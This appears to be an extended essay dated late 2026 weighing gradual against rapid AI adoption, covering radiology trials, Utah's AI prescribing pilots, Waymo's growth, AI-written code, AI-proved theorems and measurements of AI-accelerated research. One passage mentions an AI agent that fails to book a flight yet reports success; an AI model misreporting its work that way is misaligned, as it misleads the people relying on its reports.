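The best evidence that AI can improve radiology comes from the Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), as is normal in Sweden. For the other half, an AI program rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the riskiest mammograms, and one read each of the rest.

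Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. The cancers that screening missed were found between screenings, and their share was about a quarter smaller with AI. In interim results, AI also cut the work of reading images by 44 percent.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra cancers found at screening, a few of which might never have harmed anyone. The 44 percent saving also depends on the Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States one radiologist usually does, so most American clinics have no second reading to cut.

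The trial was slow for reasons that better AI could not have changed. The researchers enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and then had to wait about two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. By the time the full results came out, the program was nearly five years old.

#### What still holds adoption back

Most radiology tools look for one condition in one kind of image. About 60 percent of them look for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans, so a radiologist would need dozens of programs to cover a day's work. A tool's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital, where the equipment and patients differ. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

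The FDA demands much more of tools that work without a doctor. The maker has to show, for example, that the program will reject a blurry scan. Insurers are cautious too, because a software fault could harm many patients before anyone noticed. Some malpractice policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has checked. One of the few autonomous tools, IDx-DR, detects eye disease in people with diabetes. Its maker agrees to pay for damage from the program's errors if the clinic has followed the instructions.

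Payment rules can speed up adoption as well as slow it down. In 2001 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying radiologists $7 extra per mammogram if they used an early form of computer-aided diagnosis. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software performed 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare kept making the extra payment until 2018. Like the hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis tool, these clinics adopted a poor product quickly.

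Radiologists also do much more than read images. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that reading took only 36 percent of their time, and they spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI cut reading time by 44 percent, as in Sweden, and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 19 percent more patients:

1 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.44) = 1.19

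Even if AI read every scan, radiologists' output would rise by 56 percent, and demand could grow enough to absorb that. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, results came back in about half the time and doctors ordered more scans. Use of imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

But the 36 percent figure is old, and a reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and spend almost all their time reading images. For a radiologist who spends 90 percent of the day this way, the same calculation gives a tenfold gain. AI could replace many of these radiologists long before it threatened those who work alongside other doctors in hospitals.

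People in the field disagree about whether AI is already good enough to replace radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says it could replace a great many of them now. Narayanan doesn't think radiology is growing because of any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI, but Mousa's examples suggest there are several such skills. Better models might learn to recognise surgical staples within a year, but it would still be unclear who pays when a patient sues. Both technical and legal limits apply today, since a set of single-purpose tools couldn't take over the job even if the law allowed it. As more general models replace those tools, liability and payment will probably become the main obstacles.

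### Prescribing in Utah

Utah's government is deliberately setting the pace at which AI enters prescribing. State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). But in 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product. AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

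In January 2026 the office let the company Doctronic use a chatbot to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The chatbot can't start a new treatment or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. A physician first approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then reviews renewals soon after the chatbot issues them, and finally checks a random sample. Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now* adds that physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

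Progress has been slow. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results for the first five months, which were fairly good. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It passed the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, who thought the chatbot was too cautious in nearly a third of them. Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, so the state has begun an independent evaluation.

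In October, Utah authorised a second pilot, which goes further by letting AI write a patient's first prescription. Nolla Health uses the AI to prescribe acne treatments from a short list of drugs applied to the skin. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages in this table, and the last column follows from them.

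| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Physician reviews per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription in advance | 200 |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards | 100 |
| 3 | Later patients | One physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every side effect or escalation | 10, plus problem cases |

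To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written permission. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, so the company could spend most of that time in the final stage if all goes well.

This design delays most of the benefit. In the first stage, physicians do more work than in ordinary prescribing, because two of them have to check a decision that one would normally make. They save little time until the final stage, when the number of reviews falls by up to 90 percent at once. Someone who surveyed the pilot during its first 12 weeks would see almost no saving, but might see a very large one a month later.

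The 95 percent rule may also be stricter than it looks. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's chatbot about as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree on only 91 percent of renewals, a chatbot held to 95 percent must agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. Physicians may agree more often about acne, which is simpler. But a regulator that used the same threshold for harder decisions could keep out an AI as good as any doctor.

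The stages are lenient about rare harms. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the state can be 95 percent sure only that the true rate is below about 0.6 percent, or one in 167. That may be enough for acne cream but is far too little for a heart drug. Random checks also miss most rare errors. If AI made a dangerous mistake in one prescription per 1,000, there would be about ten such mistakes in 10,000 prescriptions, and reviewers checking a tenth of the prescriptions would find about one. The others would go unnoticed unless patients reported side effects.

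Doctors have resisted the Doctronic pilot. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it, having learned of it only after its launch. The state refused because physicians were still checking every renewal, but it has since set up a working group with the board. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns that the contract is unclear about who is accountable for injuries and that companies may later expand a tool with less scrutiny once it has been accepted. The state later changed the terms to clarify liability, and Nolla's contract forbids the company to disclaim responsibility for harm. According to Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable.

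Utah's example can support the case for either fast or gradual adoption. Within two years of creating the office, which is fast for a government, the state waived a restriction that has shaped American medicine for more than a century. About 40 more pilot proposals are waiting, and Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. But officials have to examine each proposal, and a company that succeeds in Utah still has no right to prescribe in other states.

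### Driverless cars

Google began its self-driving project, now Alphabet's Waymo, in 2009. In *Gradually, then suddenly*, a newsletter report on an industry conference, Mike (2026) recalls that driverless vehicles worked poorly in the early and mid-2010s. In one demonstration, a sort of self-driving golf cart braked so hard that it threw a laptop into the air.

Fifteen years after the project began, Waymo was giving only 50,000 paid rides a week. The number then grew tenfold in less than two years, Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The other figures in this table come from Human Progress, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* and Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026).

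| Date | Rides a week | Average increase per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 17,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 19,000 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | 15,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | more than 50,000 |

Until early 2026 Waymo was adding a fairly steady number of rides each month, so its percentage growth was slowing. The jump that spring came just after it started offering rides in four more cities. The ride counts are round numbers from company announcements, so the exact monthly rates are uncertain. In February Waymo (2026) said it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. To reach that, it would have to keep up roughly the spring's pace for nine more months. By October it was operating in 15 US cities.

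Waymo has also become faster at opening a city to everyone. In San Antonio, it invited its first riders in February and let anyone use the service in October, eight months later. In San Diego and Tampa, it began gradually admitting the public in early September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Both were fully open six weeks later.

Waymo's safety results are impressive. The company compared its crashes over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with estimates for human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. It calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injury (841 fewer in total) and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

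Waymo did this analysis itself and chooses where its cars operate, but small errors in the comparison couldn't explain such a large gap. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Americans die in traffic at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. That is too few to measure a difference reliably, even after 17 years of development.

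#### Slow technology or delayed takeoff?

Each description fits a different part of Waymo's history. Engineers needed about 15 years to make the cars dependable, and Narayanan and Kapoor draw on this experience when they claim that AI must learn from real use. Once the cars worked, passengers accepted them almost immediately. Mike describes visitors to San Francisco who are awestruck by their first ride and by about the fourth are choosing between Waymo, Uber and Lyft on price. People's reluctance to use the cars therefore contributed much less to the delay than the difficulty of making them reliable.

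A technology can grow rapidly from a tiny base and still be rare. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 equal less than 0.01 percent of one year's driving. A speaker at the conference suggested that the market for self-driving private cars could be 100 times as large as the one for taxis. Hardly any private cars can yet drive themselves without supervision.

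Further growth faces several physical limits. Companies need depots, charging points and people to clean the sensors, and the cars have to cope with faulty traffic lights. Mike's Waymo stopped in the road because a construction worker had absent-mindedly turned his sign so that it showed neither "stop" nor "slow". New places also take time to prepare, and Waymo doesn't expect to carry its first passengers in Toronto until 2028.

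Waymo's growth also depends on investors' patience. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division includes other businesses, so its results don't show how much Waymo loses on each ride. But the division's revenue rose only 8 percent in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in rides unless fares fell or the other businesses shrank. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, so it can probably keep expanding for some time.

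### Removing the person in charge

In all three fields, AI has spread more easily as an assistant than as a replacement. Half of radiologists use it, but few AI tools can read a scan alone. Doctronic's chatbot gathers information and proposes a decision, but a physician still has to approve it. Many ordinary cars help with steering and braking, but the driver remains responsible.

A doctor or driver can't step aside until someone else takes responsibility for the AI's mistakes. Doctronic, Waymo and the maker of IDx-DR have all accepted at least some of that responsibility, which may be why their products have got further than most. This suggests that a company confident enough to pay for its product's errors could speed up adoption without improving the AI, because it would give hospitals or insurers protection they now lack. A start-up might not be able to afford this, though, since one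 software fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

A gradual process can also become abrupt when the person in charge is removed. A robotaxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi because it needs both the equipment and the driver, so it saves money only once the driver is gone. Years of slow progress in a field are therefore weak evidence that the next step will be slow, especially if the AI has built up a safety record during that time.

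Believers in rapid change can object that these fields became famous examples because adoption in them was slow, much as the AI Futures Project objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on hospitals and courts. Mousa gives a counterexample from content moderation, a field with fewer obstacles, where machines make 94 percent of decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram.

The objection is weaker for radiology, because Hinton singled it out as a field he expected to change early, so its slowness was a surprise. But the objection holds for the economy as a whole, since most jobs don't require a license or put lives at risk. Health care and transport together make up less than a quarter of US GDP. Under the fixed-proportions formula from the economic models, if AI did everything else instantly and at no cost, output could still quadruple. Growth would stay gradual only if adoption were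 also slow in ordinary office work, where mistakes are usually less serious and few rules require a person to approve the result.

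## Rapid change in programming, mathematics and AI research

Programming is office work of this kind. Along with mathematics and AI research, it provides the best evidence that AI can transform a field within a year or two.

### How much code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Infobae's report on the filing adds that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers write no more code by hand than they did in 2024, Claude produces at least 44 of every 45 lines, or about 98 percent, so the 90 percent figure is probably an understatement.

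Having 45 times the code does not mean making 45 times the progress. In July, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic would imply, using a standard formula from economics:

rise in a researcher's output = (rise in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

For someone who used to spend half their time coding, the result is 8^0.5, or 2.8 times, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. With 45 in place of 8, the formula gives 6.7 times. That is far more than Anthropic believed shortly before, in August, when it said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Much of the extra code must therefore be worth less than the old code. People also have to review it, and The Decoder reports that this has become the bottleneck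 at Anthropic.

The change extends well beyond AI companies, though it is smaller outside them. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. Output per engineer nearly doubled at the business software company that He and colleagues studied, which pushed its staff hard to use AI. Microsoft's engineers merged 24 percent more code changes when they adopted agents. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 47 percent of developers used AI tools daily, about three times the share of all American employees who use them daily now.

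Technical workers believe AI's benefit to their work is growing quickly. In METR's survey, the typical respondent said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and programmers in METR's first experiment had badly misjudged their own speed.

Narayanan explains in *What will be left for us to work on?* why more code brings only a modest gain. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it. Delivery includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it. He argues that AI is speeding up only the writing and debugging, which was perhaps a third of the work. If the other two thirds took as long as before, even instant coding could raise output by at most half.

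Merged changes nearly doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, an increase above that limit. The comparison is rough because merged changes are not finished products. But software took over much of the reviewing there, which suggests that AI is starting to shorten delivery too.

### What AI proved in autumn 2026

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI proved more famous results in two months than most specialists had expected to see in their careers. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that, for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones unless P equals NP. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20.

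One concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "Ann works on Monday, or Bob is off on Tuesday, or Cara works on Friday". A condition is met if at least one part is true, and the task is to find out whether any rota meets every condition. With *n* yes-or-no choices there are 2^n possible rotas, about a million for 20 choices and a trillion for 40. Clever methods avoid checking most of them, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the work in the hardest cases must always grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero.

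In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found methods in which the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the hypothesis is false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's model found its core algorithm with no human input. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis and have now lost that support. The new methods may still be far too slow to use, and the larger question of whether 3-SAT has a truly fast solution (P versus NP) remains open.

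The other result is about finding the set of links that connects a network with the smallest total length, such as the least cable that joins a thousand towns. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the number of possible links. Computer scientists had been looking for such a method for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them.

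A major advance in theory can have very little economic value. This result will barely affect network companies, because the best earlier methods were already almost as fast.

### How conferences and archives responded

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. Its committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under experimental rules, authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

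A group of theory faculty has also urged university hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month on October 1. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Despite the cap, they rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. The cap probably affects few people, since most researchers don't finish three papers in a month even with AI.

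These institutions changed their rules within months, so institutions do not always adapt slowly. But the new rules mostly limit AI's effects. AI made papers easier to write while the number of people able to judge them stayed about the same, so conference organisers and moderators began to ration the attention each paper gets. They have not yet reorganised mathematics around AI the way factory owners eventually rearranged their machines around electric motors. A journal might do this by having a computer check every proof and asking reviewers only whether the theorem matters.

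### Why these fields moved first

When a machine can check answers, AI can be very unreliable and still be useful. Suppose it finds a correct proof in only one of every 1,000 attempts. A program such as Lean, which checks each logical step, can reject the failures automatically, so 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one correct proof:

1 − 0.999^3000 = 0.95

The capability-reliability gap that limits agents in customer service matters much less in mathematics, because people can check proofs and discard the wrong ones. In medicine, a chatbot that chose the right drug once in 1,000 attempts would be useless, because nobody can try out the other 999 on the patient. Checking a proof can also be quick. OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets computers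 check proofs, existed the next day.

Programmers have a weaker form of this advantage. They can run code and test it automatically, but tests miss some faults, and a program can pass every test without doing what the customer wanted.

The work is also entirely digital, so nobody has to build a robot or wait for a patient to recover. Few people need permission to do it, whereas Nolla Health needs Utah's written consent to move from its first 100 acne patients to the next stage. AI companies also employ many programmers and mathematicians, who can test each model on their own work and tell its developers what went wrong.

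### How much AI research AI does

AI research depends heavily on programming and mathematics, so speeding them up could start recursive self-improvement. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that "led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In about 90 percent of the work, Claude does at least large chunks under close direction, but it does none of the work completely autonomously.

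Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One copy of Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and another rated AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Because Claude was rating its own maker's use of it, the ratings may be too high. If they were equally inflated throughout, this would affect the trend less than the estimated level of AI involvement.

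Even if Claude did lead 26 percent of tasks, that would not by itself imply a dramatic speed-up. If all tasks were equally large and Claude instantly completed the ones it led, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Its help with the other tasks would add to that.

METR tried to measure the speed-up directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared how quickly the company's models had improved on a combined index of benchmark scores before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to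 1.4.

METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean AI raised the pace of improvement by about 70 percent (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further in the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

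Outsiders can't fully check this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The case for sustained acceleration also depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the results alarming, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

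#### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

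In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

Both accounts could be true. If each advance takes more research than the last, a laboratory needs more and more help from AI just to keep its pace, so AI could be contributing a lot even while progress stays steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have used the term loosely, to mean any use of AI to build better AI. The October document is stronger evidence because Google backed it with data, while an executive in an interview has an incentive to make the company's progress sound exciting. But a company may also prefer not to find an acceleration in a safety assessment, which would invite demands for stricter controls.

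### What would show that a feedback loop has begun

A one-time speed-up and the start of a feedback loop look alike at first. If AI doubles the pace of research and then gives no further boost, the pace in successive years might be 1, 2, 2 and 2. In a loop, where each model speeds up work on the next, it might be 1, 2, 4 and 8. METR has measured only the first step, from 1 to about 2.

The clearest sign of a loop would be a further rise in 2027 without faster growth in computing power or staff. The evidence would be more convincing if the rise appeared at several companies and on open-ended problems as well as benchmarks. The share of code that AI writes is poor evidence because it cannot rise much above 90 percent, no matter how fast research goes.

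A laboratory could also run an experiment, giving randomly chosen teams last year's model for six months and comparing their progress with that of teams using the latest one. If better models speed up research, the gap should widen with each generation. The experiment would be expensive, and researchers might resist it. METR had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI for its second trial.

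According to Europa Press, Anthropic regards a drastic acceleration as "imminent". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which AI comes close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. That forecast extends a trend measured over only six months, and the last tasks left to people may well be the hardest to automate.

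### Security patches for people who don't use AI

In all these fields, people feel AI's effects mainly because they or their colleagues use it, but in software security AI also affects people who don't. When somebody uses AI to find a flaw in a common program, the maker issues a patch that everyone who runs the program needs to install. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to learn what the flaw was, and AI can help them exploit it. A dental practice that has never used AI therefore has less time to update its computers than it used to.

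In April, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Such a head start does not last long. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best downloadable model in October scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

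Hurried patching can cause outages. In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. The Associated Press reported no evidence that a cyberattack caused them or that they were connected. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. One such case doesn't show that hurried patching does great harm across the economy.

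Slow institutions offer less protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks than gradualists might expect. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI delays the benefits and risks of using it, but if it takes six months to install a security patch, attackers can use AI to exploit the flaw in the meantime.

### Are these fields too small and too easy to check?

Gradualists can answer that programming, mathematics and AI research are exceptions, and on size they are right. Fewer than 2 million of the 160 million or so American employees develop software. If they earn twice the average wage and labour receives 60 percent of all income, their pay comes to about 1.4 percent of GDP:

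0.012 × 2 × 0.60 = 0.014

Even if AI did all of their work for free, the direct, one-time saving would be only 1.4 percent. Spending on AI is also still small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, less than 0.2 percent of the world economy.

But a field can matter more than its size suggests if its products change other fields. Cheaper software could help a bank or a warehouse reorganise, and better AI research would improve the tools that other fields use.

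The argument about checking is stronger, because AI still does worse on open-ended tasks than on ones a machine can check. Reviewers rejected both research papers that agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues' CRUX project. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work. METR's evidence of acceleration also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

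Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, suggest the opposite. The company had a language model sort programming problems by difficulty, and *RSI Is the New AGI* reports the share that the agent solved.

| Kind of problem | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80 percent | about 90 percent |
| Routine | 65 percent | 90 percent |
| Substantial | under 40 percent | over 80 percent |
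| Open-ended | under 20 percent | 76 percent |

The agent improved most on open-ended problems, where neither the solution nor the standard for success was clear. These are the problems on which the gradualist answer predicts the least progress. However, the figures are Anthropic's own, and even an open-ended programming problem produces code that someone can run. Starting a research project or handling an angry client gives much less feedback.

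There is also some evidence that AI can be original. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI invented a completely new construction for its proof. A checker can only confirm such a construction, so AI can be creative at least where a computer can check the result.

Companies can also make some tasks easier to check. Narayanan observes that many people in business now treat their tests of AI systems as valuable intellectual property. An insurer, for example, can write down exactly what a well-settled claim looks like and then let an agent try many times. Many office tasks could follow programming in this way, but people would have to write and maintain standards for each one.

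Other results take time to appear, however well people define success. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that Anthropic expects this to hold even if AI comes to design its own successors. The company expects that such AI still could not learn the effects of taking a drug for decades without waiting, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. It thinks these kinds of bottlenecks would still set the pace of change that most people feel.

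## How past forecasts have fared

Anthropic expects drug trials and elections to keep setting the pace but gives no date, so nobody can mark that prediction wrong. Other predictions in this debate have dates, and a few have come due. Scoring them fairly means comparing what forecasters on both sides said would happen, and by when, with what had happened by early December 2026. Wording matters as much as the date, because a forecaster who says only that something could happen can't be wrong if it doesn't, and deserves limited credit if it does.

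### What both camps expected in November 2025

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two camps' joint essay in Asterisk, contains three expectations specific enough to check.

Its signers thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, then the leading models. This looks on track, since AI has already largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. Even if AI does match or beat experts on all of them, that would do little to settle the disagreement between the camps, because Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that high scores would not make the underlying jobs easy to automate.

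The signers also wrote that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient departure time, but would not get lost on the airline's website, fail to book a flight and then report success. No outcome could prove this forecast wrong. A footnote is more useful because it records a disagreement. The *AI 2027* signers thought such flaws would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

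#### Does a proof count as a scientific discovery?

The signers' third, firmer expectation was that in early 2029 the world would probably look basically as it did in 2025, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". Within a year, AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Whether these results contradict the forecast depends on how "science" and "independently" are defined.

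The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), places pure mathematics on the borderline of science and art. It grew out of attempts to describe nature but, unlike most sciences, is not experimental. A strict reading that excludes mathematics on these grounds seems too generous to the forecast, which would then hold even if AI proved every open conjecture. The signers were describing what AI would be *able* to do, and a theorem that specialists had sought for decades is about as clear a case of new knowledge as there is.

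On independence, *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) calls the results an achievement but points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. The same is true of most human discoveries. A doctoral student who solves a problem her supervisor suggested, using published papers, still gets the credit.

People still mostly choose the problems, though, and that is a real part of research. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) dislikes asking what will happen to mathematics because the question treats mathematicians as spectators. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, says its theme is a final stronghold for human mathematicians, which is deciding what mathematics is interesting and worth doing.

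Mathematics should count, so the forecast has already failed there, more than two years early. It hasn't clearly failed for laboratory science or for the kind of open-ended research that agents did badly in the CRUX experiment. Both camps signed the essay, so both underestimated AI in mathematics.

### The assistant that would change Narayanan's mind

Few people in this debate have said in advance what would change their minds. Narayanan did so in April 2025, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked him to imagine that in 2025 or 2026 someone releases a general-purpose assistant that works out of the box, sends emails, books flights and does it well enough that he would want to use it. He replied that this would "definitely be a big shift". He named half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost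 and prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks an agent). If developers overcame all of them within a year or two, even for one application, he would significantly change his evaluation.

Products that fit the description now exist, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots. OpenAI launched Dots in September and opened them on December 2 to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

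That covers the functions and the price, but not whether the agents are reliable enough to spend money unsupervised. Muse's millions of accounts aren't evidence that they are. Some newer products are still restricted in what they can do. Platformer, for example, describes Town, a start-up's assistant that connects to the user's calendar and email, as taking only "limited action" on the user's behalf. With less than a month of 2026 left, nobody has shown that developers have met Narayanan's condition in practice. He has apparently not changed his mind, since in November he helped to found a laboratory that studies bottlenecks.

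In the same conversation, Cotra suggested another, possibly better test: whether outsiders who could see inside the AI companies would find staff deferring to AI across broad areas, letting it act at the level of a team leader, handle procurement and move significant amounts of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. The test had no deadline. It has been partly met, since Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development work, though under human supervision.

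### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In its scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A delay of a year or two would therefore not refute their forecast, although many readers took the title as a predicted date.

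The scenario makes many numerical predictions, so it is unusually easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It calculated a pace for each number, so that progress that took twice as long as in the scenario would score 50 percent. The first three rows of this table come from that post, and the others compare the scenario with later events and with the Pentagon contracts described earlier.

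| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
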